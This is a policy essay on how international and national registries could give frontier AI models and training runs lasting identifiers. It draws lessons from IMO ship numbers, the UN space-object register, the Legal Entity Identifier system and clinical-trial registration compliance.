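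The UN has two newer bodies, a scientific panel that assesses AI's risks and a forum where governments discuss rules for AI. The forum first met in Geneva in July, according to *뉴욕 유엔 총회 첫날...AI 논의가 핵보다 뜨거웠다* (정, 2026). Either body could discuss what a registry should contain, but running one would be a very different job.

### How a ship keeps its number

An international body can create a lasting identifier without issuing any numbers itself, as the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has done. In 1987 it adopted a scheme that gives each ship a number made up of the letters IMO and seven digits. The scheme was voluntary at first and became compulsory in 1996 for passenger ships of at least 100 gross tonnage and cargo ships of at least 300.

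A private company, S&P Global, issues the IMO's ship numbers free of charge. The IMO adopted numbers that Lloyd's Register, a British organisation that inspects and classifies ships, was already giving vessels for its own published register. S&P Global later took over both the numbering and the business of selling ship data. It has a commercial reason to do the work well, since its customers pay for a complete database.

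National governments register ships and oversee their safety. A ship has the nationality, or "flag", of the country whose registry lists it. That country enters the IMO number on the ship's certificates and is responsible for its safety. When the ship calls at a foreign port, inspectors there can compare the number on the certificates with the one marked permanently on the hull.

Ships often change flags, because owners sell them or look for lower taxes and looser rules. A tanker might fail an inspection in Rotterdam under the flag of Panama, then reappear with a new name, a new owner and the flag of Liberia. Its national registration would be new, but its IMO number would be the same, so an inspector in Singapore could still find the failed inspection. The number stays with the hull because Panama did not issue it and cannot cancel it, and Liberia has no reason to replace it.

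A model could change hands in the same way. If Developer A sold M to a company in Singapore, New York would lose track of it, while an identifier issued independently of both governments would link the old record to the new one. Identifiers work less well against deliberate fraud. Some tankers carrying sanctioned oil have broadcast the numbers of ships scrapped years earlier. A port inspector can at least examine the ship's hull, but a model has no physical equivalent to inspect.

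The scheme also leaves out warships, so the countries that most want to see one another's military AI projects should not expect a similar system to reveal them.

### The UN register of space objects

Ship numbers only identify ships, while the UN's register of space objects comes closer to showing what a rival government is planning. Under the Registration Convention, which opened for signature in 1975 and took effect in 1976, a country that launches an object into orbit must enter it in a national registry and report it to the UN secretary-general. The report includes the launching country, a designation or number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the object's "general function". The UN Office for Outer Space Affairs publishes the reports it receives but has no power to check them.

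Countries have registered about 88% of the satellites and other spacecraft ever launched, by that office's count. That is a high rate for a treaty with no penalties. But thousands of those satellites belong to a few very large constellations, especially SpaceX's Starlink, which the United States reports in batches. The percentage therefore reflects the habits of a few big filers more than those of the typical country. At the same rate, a registry that should hold 50 frontier models would be missing six, probably including the ones governments most wanted to know about.

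Reports are also slow. The convention sets no deadline beyond "as soon as practicable". Reports commonly reach the UN months after launch, and occasionally more than a year after. A small satellite in a low orbit can burn up before its entry appears. With a delay of a few months, a six-week training run would be registered only after it had finished.

Registry entries can contain very little information. Jakhu, Jasani and McDowell (2018), in *Critical issues related to registration of space objects and transparency of space activities*, found that no country had ever registered a space object as having a military function, though many objects plainly had one. The closest any country came was to say that an object was for its defence ministry. A field labelled "purpose of training run" would invite similarly vague answers.

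Some space objects go unregistered because more than one country could be responsible for registering them. If a company in one country owns a satellite and another country launches it, the two countries must agree on which will register it, and each may assume that the other has. An AI model could go unregistered for the same reason if one developer trained it in the United States and another carried out the reinforcement learning in a Norwegian data centre.

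Outsiders know about these faults only because they can see satellites. The American military tracks objects in orbit with radar and publishes a catalogue that anyone can compare with the UN's list. Nobody can check training runs this way, so an international registry that relied on governments' reports could be missing half its entries without anyone being able to prove it.

### Slow decisions, rival staff and absent powers

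Belfield points out that the IAEA took thirteen years from its founding to agree on its model for inspections. The ship number took nine years to become compulsory. By comparison, the EU's compute threshold was arguably out of date after three years.

The IMO has partly solved this problem. Most technical amendments to its main safety treaty take effect on a set date unless objections come from more than a third of the member governments, or from governments whose fleets together make up half the world's tonnage. An AI treaty could put its thresholds in an annex that governments could amend in the same way. But if objections were weighted by computing power instead of tonnage, the United States could block any change by itself.

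Secrecy is harder to deal with. An international operator's staff would come from its member countries, which would ideally include countries that spy on one another. An official on loan from one government could learn when another country's leading developer planned to start its next training run. Belfield thinks his agency would probably begin without China, partly because of fears of Chinese espionage. Companies may also object, as the American pharmaceutical industry did in the 1990s when it lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared for its trade secrets. The problem is not hopeless, since the Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules for protecting what inspectors learn, but those rules took countries years to negotiate.

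The absence of the United States is the most serious objection at present. On Epoch's figures, a register of computing sites without the United States would cover at most a quarter of the capacity, and one without China as well would cover a tenth. Belfield's main sanction would also fail because it depends on the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the production of advanced chips. Of these, only the Netherlands was among the first signatories of the Finnish and Norwegian call.

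A register of models would have fewer gaps than a register of sites, because member countries could require American and Chinese developers to register their models before selling them there. It would still miss models kept for internal use and training runs under way in Virginia, the cases where rival governments most need a common record.

### Linking national registries first

Governments could get part of the benefit without an international operator. Each national registry would keep its full entries confidential and publish a short record in a common format, with an identifier for the model, the developer's legal name, the date of filing and the registry that holds the full entry. An official in another country who wanted to know more about a model would then at least know which registry to ask. The World Health Organization connects national registries of clinical trials in a similar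 way.

This plan addresses the objections about speed and secrecy fairly well, because a common format needs no treaty and foreign officials see only what each home registry chooses to publish. It also avoids part of the problem posed by the American refusal, since New York must publish its list of developers anyway and could probably use an agreed format without federal approval.

Governments have begun to move in this direction. On 9 November 2026 nine governments and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Dutch government, 2026). They agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository. The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, as well as France, Japan and the United Kingdom, which had been missing from the September call in its first days. The United States, China,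 Google and Meta did not sign. The declaration covers test results rather than filings about training runs, and it does not name anyone to run the repository. But the repository will be of little use unless readers can tell exactly which model each result concerns, so whoever builds it will need identifiers. Three days later the United Kingdom and Norway agreed to work towards "more complementary and interoperable" governance of AI in their *Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which creates no legal obligations (Cabinet Office, 2026).

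The harder task is to connect registers of companies, models and, in China's case, services. China had registered 611 generative AI services by 1 November 2025, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2025). Many services can run on one model, so that figure is not comparable with a European count of models. Chinese practice offers a possible link, because an application that simply calls an already registered model goes through a separate, local registration. If the public record of each service named its underlying model, readers could connect the Chinese list with the European one.

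Linked registries can share only the information that governments already collect under national law. Countries without a registry would have nothing to contribute, and the United States currently has none at the federal level. Linking would also do little to reassure governments about each other's secret projects. It would, however, give a later treaty something to build on, just as the International Maritime Organization (IMO) built its ship identification scheme on Lloyd's Register's numbers.

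## What gets an identifier and who issues it

Linked registries would need a code for each model that is the same in every country. The agency that holds the confidential entries could issue these codes, which would fit McKernon and colleagues' preference for keeping the registry inside government. Alternatively, one body could issue the codes and each government could build its own services on top of them, as Leiserson and colleagues recommended for software flaws.

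Separation is attractive because an issuer needs to know very little. To give Developer A a code for model M, it needs to know only who A is and that it has not issued the code before. It does not need M's size, training total or test results, so a thief who broke into its computers would find only codes and company names. But M will change, and somebody must decide when the changed model needs a new code. That decision can depend on the details A most wants to protect, and an issuer that made it would become a second holder of those secrets. Separation therefore works only if the rule for when a model needs a new code is simple enough for A to apply itself and for its regulator to check afterwards.

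### What the code would name

A code could identify a training run, a set of saved weights, a family of related models or a service that customers call over the internet. These do not match one to one. M's pre-training run may produce hundreds of sets of saved weights. A family may include M and several smaller models sold under the same brand. A service combines weights with filters and standing instructions, and may send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another.

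Some developers already keep these records apart. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), a paper on further training of the Chinese DeepSeek-V4 models, describes an internal registry with separate sections for training runs, weight files, deployments and evaluations. A copy of each record is stored with the item it describes, so someone who receives the weights can trace their origin even if the central registry is down. An official registry could do the same, with linked codes for M's run, weights and service.

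The EU has part of this in a form attached to the transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The form has fields for the model's "unique identifier", the names of its public versions and any earlier models the developer built it from. But its example of an identifier is "Llama 3.1-405B", a brand name that Meta chose. Without a numbering authority, two developers could pick the same name, or one could reuse an old name for a new model. The answers also don't form a public index, because developers send them to the Commission only on request.

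### When a changed model needs a new code

The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after the large pre-training run, before or after release, as part of the same model. Under the Commission's one-third rule, however, a large enough change by an outsider creates a new model. Model M would therefore keep its identifier if Developer A did the reinforcement learning, but would need a new one if Developer B did it. This difference makes sense because the identifier should lead officials to the responsible company, which changes only in B's case.

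Whether B becomes the provider of a new model also depends on whether it knows or can estimate M's training total. If it can, the cutoff is a third of that total, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. If A has kept the total secret and B cannot estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the EU threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A modification of 10^25 FLOP would then make B the provider of a new model, even though the same modification would fall below the cutoff if A had published its figure. A registry that published training totals would remove this inconsistency.

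McKernon and colleagues prefer to register models in families, because a single name can cover many models. GPT-3 was eight models when OpenAI published it, and by 2024 the name covered at least fifty. They cite the US Food and Drug Administration, which lets a company register medicines together if they differ only in dose strength. Under their proposal, a developer would submit a full entry for a new version only if it exceeded the family's most capable version by some margin, such as 20%, in size, training computation or data. Otherwise the developer would report only the version's name. A model released more than two years after the first registration would start a new family. Every model in a family would have to meet the strictest requirement that applied to any of them, to discourage developers from putting everything in one family.

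The 20% rule has a gap if each release is compared with the one before. Four successive increases of 19% double a model's computation (1.19^4 ≈ 2.005) without requiring a full entry. Comparing each release with the last full entry would close the gap.

The table applies a mixture of the two approaches to M.

| Change | Code | Who applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
| A fine-tunes M with 10^24 FLOP | Same code, new version suffix | Developer A |
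| A compresses M's weights to lower precision | Same code, new version suffix | Developer A |
| A trains a small model to imitate M | New code, with M as parent | Developer A |
| B retrains M's published weights with 9 × 10^25 FLOP | New code, with M as parent | Developer B |
| A replaces the hosted version of M | Same code, new suffix for the service | Developer A |

In each case the overseer would write the rule, the regulator could correct a developer that misapplied it, and the issuer would only hand out the code.

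Compression usually means storing each weight in fewer bits. If M is a dense model, going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks it from 400 gigabytes to 100. Compression adds little or no training, so officials would learn little from a full registry entry. The suffix is still useful because the compressed version may behave slightly differently in safety tests.

Distillation is harder. The Commission names it among the techniques that make it unclear where a model begins and ends, and its broad reading seems to count A's own distilled versions as part of M. A separate code would be more informative, because the small model has entirely different weights and M's test results can't be assumed to apply to it. The link to the parent may also go unrecorded. B could distil M by sending millions of questions to A's public service and training on the answers. B would have good reason not to report this, and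 A might never find out.

Silent updates are probably the least settled case. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) points out that developers often replace hosted models without notice. A product like ChatGPT also combines several models with input and output filters, all of which change. A could alter what customers see by rewriting a filter without changing M's weights. The paper lists as open questions what the minimum standard for tracking updates should be, what a registry should store about them, and how anyone could verify that information. One workable minimum would be a new suffix whenever the weights change, or whenever another change materially alters the safety results A has reported. A would have to rerun its tests to find out whether a change of the second kind had occurred.

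Later research has made more progress on tracing which models a model was built from than on setting a minimum for updates. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) examined how people who publish and reuse models on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, trace a model's origins. They compare documentation, version histories and other sources, but are hindered by fragmented registries and undocumented base models. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes watermarks that developers can embed in published weights, and methods for inferring whether one model is a fine-tuned copy of another. A regulator could use these techniques to find unrecorded links between open-weight models, but they are less useful for models that developers keep private.

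*AICID* (2026), which proposes identifiers for AI "scientists" that write research papers, faces the same problem. Each code must refer to exactly one system, but the proposal has no firm test for when an updated system becomes a different one, and suggests that one could ask the system itself. More usefully, it requires a person with a verified researcher identifier to authorise each code. If a paper contains invented data, readers then know who is responsible, even if they disagree about whether the system is still the same one.

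### Serial numbers, descriptive codes and hashes

The simplest code is a serial number, but consecutive numbers let outsiders estimate how many have been issued. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians used serial numbers from captured German tanks to estimate that Germany had built 327 in August 1942, close to the true figure of 342. In the same way, a rival could use the few codes that became public to estimate how many training runs A had registered. Drawing numbers at random from a large range avoids this.

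A code could instead describe the model, with letters for the country, the developer and the year. Such codes are easy to read, but they go out of date. If A sold M to a company in Singapore, a code beginning "US-A" would mislead readers. A vehicle identification number can safely include the maker and model year because neither changes.

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a public formula calculates from a file. The widely used SHA-256 formula produces 256 bits from a file of any size. Two people with the same file get the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. Changing even one of M's 200 billion weights changes about half of the 256 bits.

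An auditor can therefore use a hash to prove that the weights it tested are the ones A released. But a hash makes a poor permanent identifier. Compression or one more step of fine-tuning produces a completely different hash, and nothing in the two hashes shows that the models are related. Saving identical weights in another file format changes the hash too. C2PA, a group that sets standards for recording where digital content comes from, notes in its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* that large models usually come as many files. Somebody also has to define which files count, and C2PA suggests one top-level record covering them all. A registry would do best to give M a permanent random number and list the hash of each version under it.

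A hash only helps people who have the file. The EU's form asks for one if the developer distributes the model, but accepts a web address if the developer offers it only as a service. The form also reserves the hash for officials, so it gives a business that downloads M no right to the hash it would need to check that its copy is genuine. The developer can address this with a digital signature, made by signing the hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm who released the file. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) proposes this for models generally.

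For a hosted model, *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes checking a hash together with a version tag. If a regulator had approved only version 2.1, a mismatch would expose an operator secretly running version 3.0. This works only if the operator cannot report the old tag. Some processors have a protected area that could, in principle, sign a statement of which weights the processor is running. Reuel and colleagues found in 2024 that existing hardware lacked the necessary firmware and that the method might slow the largest systems too much.

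Hashes may be most useful for letting the issuer assign identifiers without seeing confidential information. A could give the issuer a hash of its confidential entry, and the regulator, which has the entry itself, could later confirm that A had not changed it. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reviews systems that do something similar for whole models. They hash the data, code, settings and weights separately, combine the hashes into a single string, and store it in a record that users can add to but not edit.

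Hashing alone does not protect a short entry. EU notifications give training compute to two significant figures, which leaves 90 possible values from 1.0 × 10^25 to 9.9 × 10^25. A competitor could hash all 90 and see which matched. Adding a long random number to the entry before hashing it prevents this.

### Check digits

People copy codes into contracts, bills and incident reports, and sometimes copy them wrongly. Two extra digits can catch most of these mistakes. Under the modulo-97 method, an issuer that wants to protect the number 48213 proceeds as follows:

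1. Add two zeros, which gives 4,821,300.
2. Divide by 97 and keep the remainder, which is 12.
3. Subtract the remainder from 98, which gives 86.
4. Put 86 in place of the zeros, so the full code is 4821386.

A correct code always leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97:

4,821,386 = 97 × 49,705 + 1.

If a clerk swaps two digits and types 4812386, the remainder is 22, and the computer rejects the code. The method catches every single-digit mistake and every swap of neighbouring digits, because neither can change the number by a multiple of 97. About one in 97 randomly garbled codes passes. But a forger can calculate valid check digits for an invented code, so a buyer still has to look the code up.

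### Numbering a run before it starts

A code is most useful if A has it before the first day of training. A company can often rebuild ordinary software from its source code, but a training run involves randomness that nobody can reproduce exactly. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) concludes that the record made at the time is the only authoritative account of how a model was made. If A's logs, saved weights and cloud bills carried the code from the beginning, an investigator would not have to match them up two years later.

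In the EU, A could receive its code when it notified the Commission. A could also hold a block of unused codes, as software makers do with reserved CVE numbers, and tell only the regulator when it used one, so that the issuer wouldn't learn when A planned to train.

If A stops M's pre-training after three weeks because the model is learning badly, the run's code should stay in the register, marked "abandoned", with the computation used so far. Reusing the code for A's next run would mix up the two runs' bills. A might also return to the saved weights a year later, and the new run would then need to list the abandoned one as its parent. The regulator should ask what happened to those weights, because otherwise a developer could call a successful run abandoned and use the model internally.

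### The Legal Entity Identifier

The financial industry divides the work of issuing identifiers much as an AI registry might. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, regulators and other banks struggled to work out how much its many subsidiaries owed and to whom, partly because different databases used different names for them. In 2009, the G20 governments agreed on reforms of derivatives markets that led to the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a code for every company or fund that takes part in financial transactions.

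The system has three levels:

- The Regulatory Oversight Committee, made up of public authorities from around the world, oversees the system in the public interest. The G20 and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, gave it a charter in 2012.
- The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a Swiss nonprofit, runs the system day to day. It accredits the issuers, checks their data and publishes the combined index.
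- Competing issuers, including Bloomberg, the London Stock Exchange and several national bodies, check applicants and sell them codes.

At least two of the committee's members attend the foundation's board meetings without a vote, according to GLEIF's *ROC Observers*. A memorandum signed in October 2015 divides the supervisory work between the two bodies, according to GLEIF's *Regulatory Oversight Committee (ROC)*. The committee now also oversees the identifiers for derivatives products, which a separate company issues.

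An LEI has 20 characters. The first four identify the issuer that created it, the next 14 identify the entity, and the last two are modulo-97 check digits, calculated with the letters A to Z counting as 10 to 35. The company's country, business and owners, all of which may change, are listed in a public record attached to the code, not in the code itself.

Confidential information never passes through the issuers. When two banks trade a derivative, they report the trade to a separate database, identifying each other by LEI. Regulators can then add up one bank's trades across many reports. The issuer that sold the bank its LEI knows only the bank's name, address and corporate parents.

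Issuers set their own prices, typically around $50 to $100 a year, and pay the foundation a fee for each code. The holder must renew every year, when the issuer checks the record again. If the holder doesn't renew, the record lapses. GLEIF's *Global LEI System Business Report* (2026) counts 3.1 million active codes at the end of June, of which 38%, nearly 1.2 million, had lapsed.

A lapsed code still identifies the same company. Stephan Wolf, then the foundation's chief executive, said in WatersTechnology's *Lapsed LEIs* that such a code is not invalid. But readers can no longer be sure that the address and other details are current. An AI registry should likewise never cancel M's code when A misses a renewal, because old incident reports would still refer to it.

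Whether holders renew their codes probably depends more on whether a buyer or lender keeps asking for a valid one than on how many sellers there are. LEI Worldwide, which sells the codes, calculated in April 2026 that 60% had lapsed in the United States but only 15% in India, where the central bank ties them to continuing banking obligations. It suggests that American sellers compete to issue codes and neglect renewals, but that fits poorly with the foundation's figures, which rank the United States as the second most concentrated market after China.

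The system is better at keeping codes distinct. GLEIF's *Global LEI Data Quality Report* (2026) puts duplicates below 0.2%, and the foundation takes three days on average to resolve a challenge to a record. The system can also replace an issuer without much disruption. When the Zagreb Stock Exchange stopped issuing codes this spring, another Croatian body took over about 2,200 of them. The holders kept the same codes, including the four characters that identify the old issuer.

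Links between companies are less informative. GLEIF reports that 89% of entities say they have no direct parent, meaning that no other company includes them in its consolidated accounts. Only 4% name a parent that has an LEI. If an AI registry defined "parent model" as narrowly, most entries might accurately list no parent.

### Dividing the work for AI models

An AI registry could use existing LEIs for developers, so A would only have to give its code on New York's form. Models and training runs would need new identifiers. A committee of the agencies that receive filings could write the rules, and a small nonprofit could issue the codes. The committee could work from a charter, as its financial counterpart does, since a charter is easier to agree on than a treaty.

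Competing issuers would add little. Ten developers with five codes each would pay a total of at most $5,000 a year at LEI prices, which would not cover one salary. The nonprofit would therefore need money from governments or a levy. It could reasonably be the only issuer, though governments that distrusted it could ask for their own agencies to become issuers, each with its own prefix.

Models differ from companies most in how they can be checked. LEI issuers can compare an applicant's details with a public company register, and have fully confirmed the basic details of 87.9% of entities this way. No public register of training runs exists, so an issuer could confirm A's identity but not M's existence. Only an agency with the power to demand A's records could confirm M's existence. The issuer would therefore gain little from seeing the technical entry, which is another reason to keep the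 two jobs apart.

### Checking a code at each use

Under Hadfield's proposal, businesses would have to confirm that a model was still registered, possibly each time they sent it a request. If a hundred companies each sent M a million requests a day, the lookup service would have to answer about 1,200 queries a second for M alone. That is feasible, but the service would also have to be extremely reliable, since even 99.9% uptime means almost nine hours of downtime a year. If businesses had to stop whenever they got no answer, an attacker could halt much of the economy's use of AI by disabling the lookup service, but if they could continue without an answer, the same attack would keep a suspended model in use.

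Letting each company rely on an answer for an hour solves most of this. The hundred companies would then send 2,400 queries a day, and short failures would go unnoticed, but a suspension could take up to an hour to reach everyone. The answer should also name the authority behind it, since New York might suspend M while the EU left it registered.

Each query tells the operator which company is using which model, and when. Even an operator that held no confidential entries could therefore build a commercially valuable picture of the AI market. Companies can avoid sending queries by downloading the whole list and checking it themselves, as anyone can already do with the LEI index, which is far larger than a list of frontier models would be. Alternatively, the operator could give A a signed statement every hour that M was registered, and A could pass it on with M's answers, so that the operator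 never learned who the customers were. Web security has also moved away from live queries. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that issues the certificates browsers use to recognise genuine websites, shut down its live lookup service in August 2025, largely because the queries revealed which sites people visited. It now publishes lists of cancelled certificates instead.

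## Whether developers file and keep entries up to date

A code for M is useful only if Developer A files an entry under it and corrects the entry when M changes. Developers might comply best with a government agency, because it can fine them. The best evidence on this comes from clinical trials. Drug companies and universities have had to register trials for more than twenty years, under pressure from medical journals and the law, and outsiders have counted how many complied.

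### Why researchers register trials before they start

Researchers and drug companies used to publish the trials that went well and leave many of the others unpublished. Sim and Detmer (2005) recount in *Beyond Trial Registration* that GlaxoSmithKline paid $2.5 million in 2004 to settle a lawsuit over suppressed results showing that its antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. A doctor who had read only the published trials would have thought the drug safer than it was.

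Researchers could also decide what a trial was meant to measure after they had seen the data. Suppose a drug does nothing, and a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. The chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

A researcher who picks that outcome afterwards can publish a useless drug as a promising one.

Registering a clinical trial before the first patient joins makes it harder for researchers to withhold results or change the primary outcome by which they judge the treatment. The entry shows that the trial exists, so others can ask for missing results, and it records the outcome the researchers chose in advance. AI developers could face similar temptations. A developer might never mention a run that produced a dangerous model, or might report only the safety tests that a model passed. If the developer files before training,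 officials know what it should report later and roughly when.

### The journals' deadline of 2005

A 1997 law required American companies to register trials of new drugs for serious or life-threatening conditions. The National Library of Medicine, a federal agency, opened ClinicalTrials.gov for this purpose in 2000, but many companies did not comply fully. In September 2004, a committee of editors from leading medical journals announced that their journals would consider a trial for publication only if researchers had registered it before enrolling patients. Trials already under way had until 13 September 2005 to register.

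*Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) reports that the number of entries rose by 73% in a period of less than five months that spanned the deadline.

| Entries at ClinicalTrials.gov | 20 May 2005 | 11 October 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 13,153 | 22,714 |
| Company studies under a federal new-drug application | 2,010 | 3,516 |
| Company studies outside that system | 77 | 1,348 |
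| Treatment trials from universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 |
| Treatment trials from federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 |

The 1997 law did not cover company studies outside the new-drug system, so it did not cause the rise from 77 to 1,348. Nor did a change of operator, since the same agency ran the registry throughout. Public anger over paroxetine and the painkiller Vioxx probably contributed, but it doesn't explain why weekly registrations jumped just before and after 13 September. Registrations also peaked that month in Japan's registry, which a network of university hospitals runs, according to *Review of the registration of clinical trials in UMIN-CTR*. Registrations therefore surged under two different operators when the journals threatened to refuse papers.

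The journals still cared who ran a registry. They accepted only registries that were owned by nonprofits and free for anyone to search. At first only ClinicalTrials.gov met these conditions, according to *The ICMJE and URM*. The journals' review two years later, *Clinical trial registration* (Laine, Horton and colleagues, 2007), called independence from for-profit interests "critical". By then ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 40,000 trials. A gatekeeper, a third party that refuses to deal with the unregistered, may insist on an operator it trusts.

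The journals got people to register trials, but often not to fill in the entries properly. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 entries for drug and vaccine trials gave no specific drug name. Some companies wrote phrases like "investigational drug" instead. The library's staff could reject a blank answer but could do little about a vague one, because the law did not specify how informative the name had to be. Merck had corrected nearly all its entries by October, but Zarin and colleagues found that Novartis stated a primary outcome for only eight of the 239 trials it registered over the summer. The EU avoids this problem for training computation by requiring a figure and the method used to produce it.

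Researchers still break the journals' registration rule two decades later. Nelson, Tse and colleagues, in *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, examined 434 trial papers from the summer of 2024 and found a registration number in 82.7% of them. In a closer look at 100 of the papers with numbers, they found that 23 of the trials had been registered after they began and that 25 of 135 primary outcomes did not match the registry. The 434 papers came from 322 journals, many of which never belonged to the editors' committee. Even so, an editor who receives an important paper about a trial that was registered late has a difficult choice, because rejecting it would deprive doctors of the results and would not fix the late registration.

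A journal also checks registration only once, when a paper arrives. It can't enforce registration on a company that never submits a paper, or make anyone update an entry after publication. That left it to the law to require companies to post results in the registry and keep their entries current.

### The American law of 2007

In 2007 Congress widened the duty to register and added a duty to report results. Disputes over which trials the law covered lasted until detailed regulations took effect in January 2017. They set four main deadlines:

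- The sponsor, usually the company or university in charge, registers the trial within 21 days of enrolling the first participant.
- It reports most important changes, such as the end of recruitment or a new contact, within 30 days.
- It reviews the rest of the entry at least once a year.
- It submits results within a year of the primary completion date, when researchers take the last measurement of the primary outcome.

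Sponsors can sometimes obtain a delay, for instance if a drug is not yet on the market. If a sponsor ignores a formal notice, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can fine it $10,000 a day, an amount that rises with inflation.

Three University of Oxford researchers tested whether sponsors reported clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov as the law requires (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020, *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*). They downloaded the whole registry repeatedly from March 2018 to September 2019 and wrote software that applied the regulations to each entry. Of 316,342 trials, 4,209 were due to have reported results. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of these on time (40.9%), or 63.8% including late reports. The on-time rate had stopped improving by July 2018.

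US government-sponsored trials did worst, with 31.4% reported on time. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of reporting on time were about three times as high for companies as for universities and similar sponsors. But once a trial was overdue, companies were more likely than other sponsors to leave it unreported, perhaps because some withheld results deliberately. The odds of reporting on time were nearly twelve times as high for the most experienced sponsors as for the least experienced. That is encouraging for AI, because frontier developers are few and have large legal departments. But a registry of ten developers can be badly incomplete if one of them doesn't file.

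The authority of the FDA and the European Medicines Agency was not enough to get most sponsors to report trial results on time. DeVito and colleagues estimated that the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion in fines by September 2019, but they found no record that it had collected any. The same group had earlier found 49.5% compliance in the European Union, where the European Medicines Agency runs the trial register.

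### Enforcement since 2020

The FDA has since used its powers slightly more. It first sends a private warning, called a pre-notice, and then a public notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that doesn't act within 30 days of the public notice risks a fine. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports that, as of April 2026, the agency had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and eight public notices since 2021. None had led to a civil penalty, according to Columbia Gorge News. When campaigners petitioned for fines, the agency agreed to publish its pre-notices but refused to promise penalties, citing its discretion (Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*).

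On 30 March 2026 the FDA wrote to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials that appeared to lack results or had not passed the library's quality checks. The agency said it had found no results for 29.6% of the trials that were very likely required to report them. The equivalent figure in the Oxford study was 36.2%, which suggests some improvement, but the two counts use different methods, and a court ruled in 2020 that the duty to report also applied to many trials from before 2017. The FDA also counts a trial as reported even if its results arrived five years late. In October the agency sent noncompliance letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

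The FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, blames companies that suppress unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers who write about FDA rules, think most failures come from missed deadlines, staff turnover and confusion over whose job it is to report. Some sponsors no longer exist. Each explanation is probably true of some companies. Reminders and a named deputy help a company that forgets, while one that is hiding something will respond only to a penalty or to a check it can't control.

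An AI registry could charge penalties automatically, so that they depend less on an official's willingness to impose them. Britain's company registry automatically charges a private company £150 when its accounts are up to a month late, rising to £1,500 after six months. Larger charges would be appropriate for AI developers. New York would have to amend its law to charge penalties automatically, because the law requires a hearing before each fine.

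### Naming those who are late

Ben Goldacre, one of the Oxford researchers, argued for public audits in *How to Get All Trials Reported* (2015). His group, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science, now runs a website, *Who’s sharing their clinical trial results?*, that lists each overdue trial, its sponsor and the fines the government could have imposed. The site was still publishing new data in November 2026. Nobody has shown how much it changes sponsors' behaviour, and the overall reporting rate did not rise during the Oxford study, when the site was already running.

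The clinical trial tracker works because each entry contains the date on which results are due. American law holds sponsors to the dates they enter, so a university that forgets to record a trial's delay, and therefore appears to be late, is in breach. A registry of training runs could easily adopt this rule. A developer would enter the date it expected a model's pre-training to finish, and if it had reported nothing two weeks after that date, software would mark the entry overdue. The registry could publish the number of overdue entries for each developer without revealing their contents.

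A tracker can find registered trials with missing results, but not trials that nobody registered. It can also mislead readers about trials that no law covers. In October 2020, thirty British universities had 1,468 trials on ClinicalTrials.gov without results, but *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that the American reporting law applied to only four of those trials.

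Duplicate entries can also distort counts. A trial with hospitals in the United States, Japan and Germany may have an entry in each country's registry, with a different number each time. If the sponsor posts results in only one, the other two look overdue. The World Health Organization (WHO) combines national registries' records in one search site and tries to match duplicates. It also offers a universal trial number that sponsors can add to every entry, but this helps only if they request it early and remember to use it. If registries used the same code for each AI model, they would avoid most of this matching.

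### When a developer should update an entry

Clinical trials suggest that a yearly review is too slow for the changes that matter most, and New York's two-year renewal is slower still. A better rule would set a deadline for each important event, based on how quickly officials might need to act. The table shows one workable scheme. It assumes that A starts six weeks of pre-training for M on 5 April and starts M's reinforcement learning on 1 September. The reinforcement learning also takes six weeks, because this time A uses 50,000 chips for it.

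| Event | Deadline | What A would file for M |
|---|---|---|
| Training starts | Before the first day | By 4 April: a forecast of 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP and an end date of 17 May |
| The forecast total crosses a threshold | 7 days after the developer adopts the new plan | By 17 August, if A approves the reinforcement learning on 10 August: a forecast of 1.08 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Major modification | Before further training starts, if it will add more than 20% to the total | By 31 August: the number of chips, their location and an end date of 13 October |
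| Release, including routine use by the developer's own staff | 14 days before | By 18 October, if A's engineers start using M on 1 November: the final training total and test results |
| Theft of the weights | 24 hours after the first good evidence | By 9 a.m. on 11 February, if A finds the evidence at 9 a.m. on 10 February |
| Transfer to another company | 7 days after, from both seller and buyer | By 8 June, if A sells M on 1 June |
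| Retirement | 30 days after | By 31 October, if the buyer withdraws M on 1 October: whether it has kept or deleted the weights |

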